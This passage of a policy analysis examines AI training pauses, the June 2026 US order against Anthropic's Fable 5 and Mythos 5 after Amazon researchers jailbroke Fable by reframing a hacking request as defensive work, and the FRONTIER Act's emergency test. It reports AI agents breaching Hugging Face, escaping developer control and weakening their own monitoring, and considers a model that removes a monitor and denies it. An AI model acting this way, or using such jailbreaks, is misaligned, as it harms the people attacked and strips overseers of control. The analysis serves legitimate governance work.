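The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the figure comes from the group's model of AI progress and is probably slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but not its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, so the run that starts in January can make up most of the lost time.

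Amodei also announced an experiment that Lifland expects to matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both results depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

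The two-to-three-day estimate is good evidence that the delay gives society little extra time. But it doesn't fully measure how well the delay serves Anthropic's stated aim of having better security and alignment when the run began. One hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. If that work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay is useful even if the finished model arrives only three days later.

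### Evidence of danger and missing evidence of safety

A developer can stop a training run because it has evidence that the run is dangerous, as when agents in training break into another company, or because it lacks evidence that the run is safe. The second reason applies to both the November delay and the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 for any model close to a level whose safeguards were not ready.

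A training run can be stopped for lack of safety evidence even when there is no sign that anything has gone wrong. Similarly, an airline does not let a plane take off with its safety inspection unfinished, even if nobody suspects a fault. Suppose the best available estimate gives a model a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An official who had to prove that catastrophe was more likely than not would fall far short, but a developer who had to show the chance was below 0.1 percent would also fail. For any model in the wide range between those two standards, whether the run goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof.

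This rule is easier to apply before a run begins. There are no new weights to steal or new agents to contain then, so waiting avoids all the risk from that model, but a halt midway leaves a partly trained model that the developer still has to guard. A developer that plans a late start can also find other work for its chips and staff. The biologists of 1974 had the same advantage, since they mostly asked colleagues not to begin certain experiments.

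Delaying the start of a training run is also easier to justify than halting one. If a developer wants to stop a run days after accepting its safeguards, its staff and investors will ask what changed. The answer will usually be evidence of danger, such as an incident or an unexpected test result. If nothing changed, the developer should have raised the problem before the run started.

A developer cannot test a model before training it. When deciding beforehand, it has to argue from its security, monitoring and forecasts and from the behavior of earlier models, and any of these may turn out to be a poor guide. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by setting points during the run at which the company would test again. If a developer agrees in advance to continue past each point only after a satisfactory test, an overdue test is reason enough to stop midway.

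Someone also has to judge whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Lotz reports no specific score or security level that Anthropic must reach before January. Without one, the company could start on schedule and say it had met its standard. Lifland expects disputes over such judgements to be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check without deciding whether any model is safe.

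### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument against a unilateral pause is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

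An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful company and its rival are equally likely to build a very powerful model first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company does and 20 percent if the rival does. The overall risk is then 15 percent.

| What the careful company does | Its own risk | Chance that the rival is first | Overall risk |
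|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Delays for six weeks | 8% | 55% | 14.6% |
| Stops for a year | 5% | 90% | 18.5% |

On these numbers, a short delay is worthwhile but a long one backfires. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic evidently thought it could accept the delay. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a year-long halt than against a brief one.

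The result also depends on the company being more careful than its rival. If its own risk is 20 percent, the same as its rival's, stopping for a year does not increase the danger. Every developer has a financial reason to believe it is the careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

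Competition is also a weak excuse for continuing a training run when there is evidence that the run is doing harm. If the model is attacking other companies' computers during training, halting the run prevents those attacks, whichever developer is ahead. By contrast, halting a run because of the model's hacking skills may prevent only a few weeks of danger if a rival will soon release a model with the same skills.

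Anthropic's own conduct is also open to criticism. Amodei warns that AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and says AI has begun to play that role at Anthropic too. In the same year, the company withdrew its promise to pause. The November delay only partly answers this criticism. It showed Anthropic would give up some time for safety, but the company did not restore the promise or stop trying to lead.

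Some critics found the new measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if the edge could be anywhere, but less fair if developers can use tests to detect some of the danger in advance, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that a company can raise its rivals' standards by example, but argues that Anthropic's own standards are still inadequate and that its attempt to lead also makes its rivals go faster.

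### Slowing together

Many people inside the companies want a way to slow down without falling behind. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research.

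The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Being able to slow down would require ways to check that everyone was complying. Amodei's September plan goes further. It starts by placing outside evaluators in each company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeks agreements with authoritarian governments. Some coordination between competitors raises legal problems, so Amodei thinks it will need government support.

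A shared slowdown would make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, because no single developer would lose its lead if the alarm proved false. Mistakes would still do harm, since patients might wait longer for a useful drug and a country outside the agreement could catch up. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the letter but warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The letter does not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown once the tools exist.

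## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: acting on disputed evidence

Anthropic chose its November delay and set the terms itself, but in June 2026 the US government had given it 90 minutes to comply with an order. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

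The order stopped access to released models but did not stop any training, and Anthropic remained free to work on its next model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls the order the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model. Officials had about a day to decide whether a disputed test result justified acting. An official asked to halt a training run could easily have as little time and equally disputed evidence.

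### The report from Amazon

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, its abilities were similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too good at finding software flaws for general release. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a few vetted organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The company released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

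Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Broadly, they took a request that Fable had refused and presented it as routine defensive work. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

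### Two accounts of June 12

In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

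Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was behind the order, and it described the finding as narrow, involving a few simple flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on June 30.

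David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. Reece (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration acted "reluctantly" after making "a reasonable safety request". Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, including one over military use of its models.

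Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter itself. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor, citing one unnamed source, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

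These are separate concerns, and the order doesn't address them equally well. A ban on foreign nationals makes some sense against foreign spies, but an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. If the government had good evidence that a foreign military might obtain the models, it has not made it public.

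### What the evidence showed about danger

The underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that Anthropic itself had written the legal case for the order by describing its product as a weapon. Girnus has a point, because officials could reasonably treat a developer's own warnings as evidence of what its model could do.

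Officials also had results from tests on government systems. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An official cited by the Associated Press, in a story carried by KIRO 7, described the testing but also said, according to Capacity, that finding certain flaws within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official's more limited claim is still evidence of a serious ability.

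The evidence above concerns the model behind the safeguards. Amazon's report was much weaker evidence about whether the public could get past those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it. She says in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into working test scripts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos versions could turn such a demonstration into a complete autonomous attack.

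A minor jailbreak could still be a sign that a worse one exists, but it is a weak sign if testers would probably find a minor one anyway. Suppose officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that Fable's safeguards had a serious hole. If testers would find a minor jailbreak 99 percent of the time when there is a serious hole, and 95 percent of the time when there isn't, finding one raises the chance only to 10.4 percent. Before the launch, testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so one more should not have changed anyone's view much.

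### Comparison with models already available

A simple way to judge a report like Amazon's is to give the same tasks to models already available to the public. If those models do as well, withdrawing the new model achieves little, because an attacker can switch to one of them.

Anthropic made this comparison and found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. For the single exploit, all eight models it tested, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable.

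Anthropic had an interest in this result, but independent experts agreed with it. Stamos led an open letter from security executives and researchers, which had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14. The Associated Press later counted more than 100, in a story Broadband Breakfast ran as *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The signers argued that other models had the same ability and that the order had taken the best tools away from people defending computer systems. Moussouris notes that the other signers had not read Amazon's report, so their number adds little evidence beyond what Moussouris found by reading it.

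An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The official was comparing the underlying models, while Anthropic compared what the jailbreak produced. The official's comparison matters only if the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, and nobody has shown publicly that it did.

Anthropic's comparison also has a weakness, because the tasks were too easy to separate a strong model from a weaker one. The eight matching results show that Amazon's report proved little, but they don't show how much the jailbreak could have unlocked. A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and older models cannot. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 40 out of 50 such tasks and the older models solve none. The administration would have been right to worry if Fable solved 30 with the jailbreak, and Anthropic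 would have been right if Fable solved only one. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its June 30 account includes no scores from such a test.

Comparing new models with existing ones can also let danger build up gradually. If each new model were 10 percent more dangerous than the best one available, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, even though no single release looked alarming. Officials therefore also need a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be. The comparison matters much less once a model is attacking outsiders, as in the Hugging Face breach.

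### Whether there was time to check

If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, a deadline measured in hours would have been reasonable. Fable was available to the public, so attackers could have started using it that night. A foreign developer could also have copied its skills by training on its answers, and a later order could not have undone that.

But Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, and officials did not publicly identify one. Anthropic could withdraw the model from the servers it ran on at any time, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse. The main risk of waiting a day would have been that anyone who knew the technique could misuse the model during that time.

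The government's earlier conduct also makes the deadline hard to explain. Citing *The Washington Post*, Herrera and Nolan report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. They add that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by sharing Mythos with about 50 organizations outside a government-approved list. Yet a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the planned release date several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, in the version carried by teiss). Both sources favor Anthropic. If they are right, the main new evidence on June 11 was Amazon's report, which was too weak to justify a 90-minute deadline.

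### What changed by June 30

The government ended the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organizations and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate. On June 30, he lifted the remaining controls, including those on Fable 5. By then Anthropic had produced new evidence, added a safeguard and made several promises.

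| Kind of change | What was new | What it says about the original danger |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's comparison with eight other models, and government tests of the old and new safeguards | The jailbreak was probably minor |
| Safeguard | A classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases | Little, since it would reduce the risk from a minor or a serious jailbreak |
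| Promises | Earlier government access to new models, faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research | Nothing |

The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, ran the government tests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view accurately, it is the best evidence that the June 12 order was a false alarm, because it comes from experts in the department that issued the order. The researchers do not appear to have published their results.

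Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block the behavior would make the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of tighter limits on coding after the model came back.

Because everything changed at about the same time, we can't tell from the lifting of the controls whether officials had changed their minds about the danger. They may have decided that the jailbreak was minor, or that it was serious but Anthropic had fixed it. The promises make this harder to judge. Early access to Anthropic's next model may be good policy, but it does not make Fable 5 any safer. When officials accept such promises in return for lifting an emergency order, they give people reason to suspect that they issued the order partly to get those promises.

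### Would the same bar stop every release?

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. The company suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts agree. If so, a rule against any model with a known jailbreak would apply to every model that people tested hard enough, and it would not help officials tell dangerous models from safe ones.

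The administration's standard was narrower than that, because it also required Mythos-level abilities. According to the official, only Anthropic's models had those in June. But rivals were catching up, and by late June the government was reviewing OpenAI's next models before their release. Anthropic's argument was therefore exaggerated at the time but would have become more accurate with each new generation of models. Officials seem to have recognized the problem. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, they had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They later accepted one that blocked a single known technique 99 percent of the time.

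Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. The draft uses four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Based on the published accounts, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion and fairly low on the third, because it required manual steps. It might score high on the last, since the wording was simple. The companies drafting the scale have a stake in how strict it is, but it does take into account how much danger a jailbreak adds, which Sacks left out of his argument.

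The best reply to Anthropic is that officials sometimes have to act before they can prove harm, because waiting until a hacker has used a jailbreak against a hospital or a bank would be too late. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was a mistake, agrees in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He argues that the White House needs the power to have a model like Fable taken offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, but that people must then examine its claims. He also thinks Anthropic should have voluntarily taken Fable down when officials asked.

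This reply justifies a short suspension much better than an 18-day one. On June 11, officials had a warning from a credible company about a model whose developer had called its abilities dangerous. Taking Fable offline for a weekend while they checked would have been a reasonable precaution. But Anthropic said it had confirmed by the evening of June 12 that other models could match the results in the report. Government testers could have repeated that work by Monday and also tried the jailbreak on harder tasks. After that, the government should have kept the order in force only if those tests produced a bad result or it had separate evidence that a foreign military was likely to get the models.

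The government may have had such evidence and kept it secret. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that whether the order was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. None of that requires describing the jailbreak. Anthropic also wanted a public process, and Politico later published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

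A dispute like this over a training run would be harder to settle, because outside experts would have no public model to try. In the Axios article *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are due for release. This would help in part, because officials who received an alarming report about a checkpoint would have recent results to compare it with and evaluators who already knew how to test it.

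## The FRONTIER Act's test for an emergency order, and its rivals

When officials restricted Fable 5 in June, no statute set out how much evidence they needed before calling a model dangerous. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) proposed one. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that they drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover all or part of training, release or use inside the company, such as only reinforcement learning that lacks a particular safeguard.

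### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
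- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions roughly match the three claims that evidence for a halt must support. The amount of harm concerns capability, the list of incidents concerns the route, and the word "imminent" concerns timing. The bill does not specify how likely the harm must be. "Foreseeable and material" rules out far-fetched and trivial risks, but an official who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe cannot tell from the text whether that is enough.

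The single-incident rule could determine whether a series of attacks meets the threshold. Suppose a model's agents attack 40 hospitals and do $50 million in damage at each. The total is $2 billion, but if a court treated the attacks as 40 incidents, none would come close to the threshold.

The bill also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This would weaken Anthropic's main defense in June, which compared Fable 5 with other AI models. Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" and therefore outside the weapons category. The two provisions support opposite conclusions, and a hearing would probably have to settle which one controls.

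The meaning of "imminent" is even less certain. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If "present" describes the risk, a model with a small but material chance of causing a catastrophe next year already poses an imminent risk today, and "imminent" adds almost nothing. If "present" describes the harm, the catastrophe has to be under way or close.

The ordinary meaning of "imminent" favors the narrower reading, but other parts of the bill favor the broader one. The Secretary may skip advance notice only if the imminence of the risk leaves no time for it, so some imminent risks must leave time for notice. The Secretary may also renew a final order every 90 days on a new finding, which suggests that the drafters expected some risks to stay imminent for months. Because the bill supports both readings, a developer and an official could agree on all the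 facts about a training run and still disagree about whether the law allowed a halt.

The bill also may not cover unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. Read strictly, this leaves out a pretraining run that has not yet used that much computing. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they count a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" such a model. Changing a few words in the definition would make clear that it covers such runs.

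### A preliminary determination, then a finding

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must state the preliminary basis in the order but does not need a technical assessment. The bill does not define a preliminary determination or require any particular kind of evidence, such as a test result or a log, so a credible phone call might be enough.

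A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, and the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any. An official who wanted to keep their discretion could therefore avoid the assessment by never publishing a method, when the bill should encourage publication.

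The developer can ask for a hearing on a provisional order, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence." The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the Secretary must justify the order but does not say how strong the evidence must be.

Federal contracting rules also use "adequate evidence" as the standard for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct. In those rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act occurred, and in 1972 a federal appeals court compared it to probable cause. If hearing officers borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not. The comparison is imperfect because a contractor's suspension concerns something it may already have done, while an order under Section 8 mostly concerns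 what a model might do next. Adequate evidence of a 2 percent risk of catastrophe might be easy to find, and the outcome of the hearing would then depend on whether a 2 percent risk is material.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary must serve a written explanation of why with the order. This requirement would have improved on the June order, about which Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Every order must also describe the conduct that creates the risk and state the conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

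A provisional order expires within 45 days, courts can review final orders, and violations can bring large fines or prison.

### Where the evidence would come from

The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organizations, outside evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. If a verifier determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

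The 72 hours start when the verifier makes its determination, which could itself take much longer to reach. A referral would still be valuable evidence, because it would come from people who can see the company's unredacted records without relying on an official's account. Verifiers would also have to report within seven days if new information, including an unexpected ability, invalidated an earlier favorable assessment. The report would have to address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. An unexpected jump in capability could therefore start an inquiry without being enough for an order.

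Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception.

### Modified and derived models

An emergency order would automatically cover any version of the model made by changing its weights, such as by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. The Secretary could exempt models from either rule.

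The rule for modified models is sensible because a few hours of extra training do not make a dangerous model safe, and without the rule a developer could escape an order by making a trivial change. The rule also removes the need to find every copy before issuing the order, which matters because OpenAI took more than a week to find the last checkpoint related to its research model.

The rule for derived models relies on weaker evidence, since a model trained on another's outputs may not acquire its dangerous behavior. The rule applies only to models developed after the order, so it would not cover a related model the company had already finished unless the Secretary named it. An order would also not bind a rival that had copied the model's outputs on its own, because it applies only to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

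### Three facts under the FRONTIER test

The Hugging Face breach comes closest to passing the test. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so the incident was of a kind the Act lists. But nobody reported injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that a similar attack could foreseeably do that much harm. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so agents with control of its servers might have tampered with software used worldwide. That could plausibly have caused a billion dollars in damage, but in July nobody had evidence that the agents were trying to do it.

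The reporting rule might have helped more than the emergency power. OpenAI's responders concluded on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define, a report would have been due by July 8. The agents reached Hugging Face's production servers on July 11. An official who received the report on time could have used a provisional order to stop the hacking tests until OpenAI showed that the tests were isolated. The official would have had good evidence of how harm could happen and how soon, but little evidence of how large it could be.

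A week later, the evidence about scale was much better. But an order has to name the developer, and nobody connected the attack to OpenAI until around July 20, after OpenAI had stopped the tests. An order could still have kept the research model from running in the days before OpenAI ended all work on it, though halting OpenAI's unrelated training would have needed separate evidence.

Astra's "Critical" rating has the opposite weakness. It is good evidence of scale because OpenAI built the category for dangers much larger than the bill's threshold, although in August the company said only that it could not rule out this level of hacking ability. But Astra was unreleased, and the rating did not show that anyone was stealing the model or that it was attacking anybody.

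If "present" describes the risk, the Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order, because a model this capable might be stolen or escape at any time. If the harm itself has to be near, the rating does not meet the test. The bill also requires the Secretary to determine that the risk exists, and "cannot rule out" falls short of that. The best order in August would have let work on Astra continue only under specified security measures. OpenAI had already begun imposing such measures, which would have made an order harder to justify.

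Unexplained deception found in training would fail almost every part of the test. Suppose a checkpoint in a reinforcement learning run removes a monitor, then denies it, and nobody can work out why. This might count as evading the developer's control, but it doesn't show that the model could kill 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, or that it is about to try.

The developer might not even have to report the case. Deception that subverts a developer's monitoring is a critical safety incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and nobody can say whether unexplained deception does that. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, even though the case is worrying because the deception is unexplained. A better rule would require a report whenever a model deceives its developer about a safeguard, except in a test designed to provoke deception.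 The official in charge of AI security could then order a new assessment from the verifier, as the bill already allows for the largest developers. An assessment would cost far less than a mistaken halt and might explain the deception.

### A definition written for paperwork

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53, California's transparency law, and adds cyber weapons. In a transparency law, the definition mostly determines what companies have to write about, so a vague phrase such as "foreseeable and material" does little harm. A company that reads it too broadly writes a few extra pages. In an emergency law, how the same phrase is interpreted determines whether tens of thousands of chips must stop running.

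The list of incidents also works better for disclosure than for emergency orders. It leaves out skill at AI research, the danger behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, so the Secretary would have to wait until a model with that skill also seemed likely to evade control or cause another listed incident. Any list will miss dangers that nobody expected. A company can add a new danger to its next report, but an official who has to act on one immediately must fit it under the list's existing wording.

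Sharing a definition would let officials use the assessments developers already make under it as evidence. But if admitting to a "catastrophic risk" in a safety report could help justify a halt, developers' lawyers would have a reason to make the reports less candid. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the SB 53 definition for reports and writing a separate test for orders, with a stated probability or at least a list of the factors that make a risk material.

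### What the alternatives require

| Measure | Evidence needed | Must an incident come first? | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A preliminary determination, then a written finding, of imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A determination that a listed incident has occurred | Yes | Not stated |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Enough to persuade a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk | No | Described as covering release and use |
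| EU AI Act | For safety measures, a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | No | Doubtful before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | One listed trait | No | Yes |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order, but only after a "covered incident" has happened. One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or concealing an action from a monitoring system. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarizes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, but the bill's definition is broader and covers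 any unintended goal that a model pursues outside structured testing.

This almost reverses the results of the FRONTIER test. The October cases, in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, would probably qualify, though nobody was hurt. Astra's rating would not, because a test score is not an incident. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify, because the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking a hacking test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The printed text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the drafters could not have written it with that attack in mind.

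The bill never mentions training. It lets the Secretary order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and its examples include shutting a model down and stopping inference. Stopping inference would also stop reinforcement learning, but not pretraining. The bill would not cover a developer with no product on sale.

Requiring an incident makes the test easier to apply, because officials and companies can check whether something has happened more easily than whether it is about to. But it also guarantees that officials act late. Acting late is tolerable if the incident is a concealed log entry, but much less so if it is the first ten deaths.

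Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, sets nearly the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but they would register with the government without needing a license.

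Safety advocates, including Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft left him "viscerally angry". They are right that the government would need to do more before acting, but this may not slow it down much, because a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours in a real emergency. A judge might also have prevented the June mistake by asking what Fable 5 could do for an attacker that other public models could not. The harder problem is that the government would need evidence it could present in court on the first day, when it may have only an alarming report and the company may not yet have handed over its logs.

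In a June policy paper, Anthropic (2026) listed court enforcement as one way to prevent overreach, but said that in cases of imminent catastrophic risk the government could be allowed to act first, with its action reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would combine the FRONTIER Act's speed with review by an outside judge. Anthropic applied the idea to restrictions on releasing and using models, but it would also work for a short halt to training.

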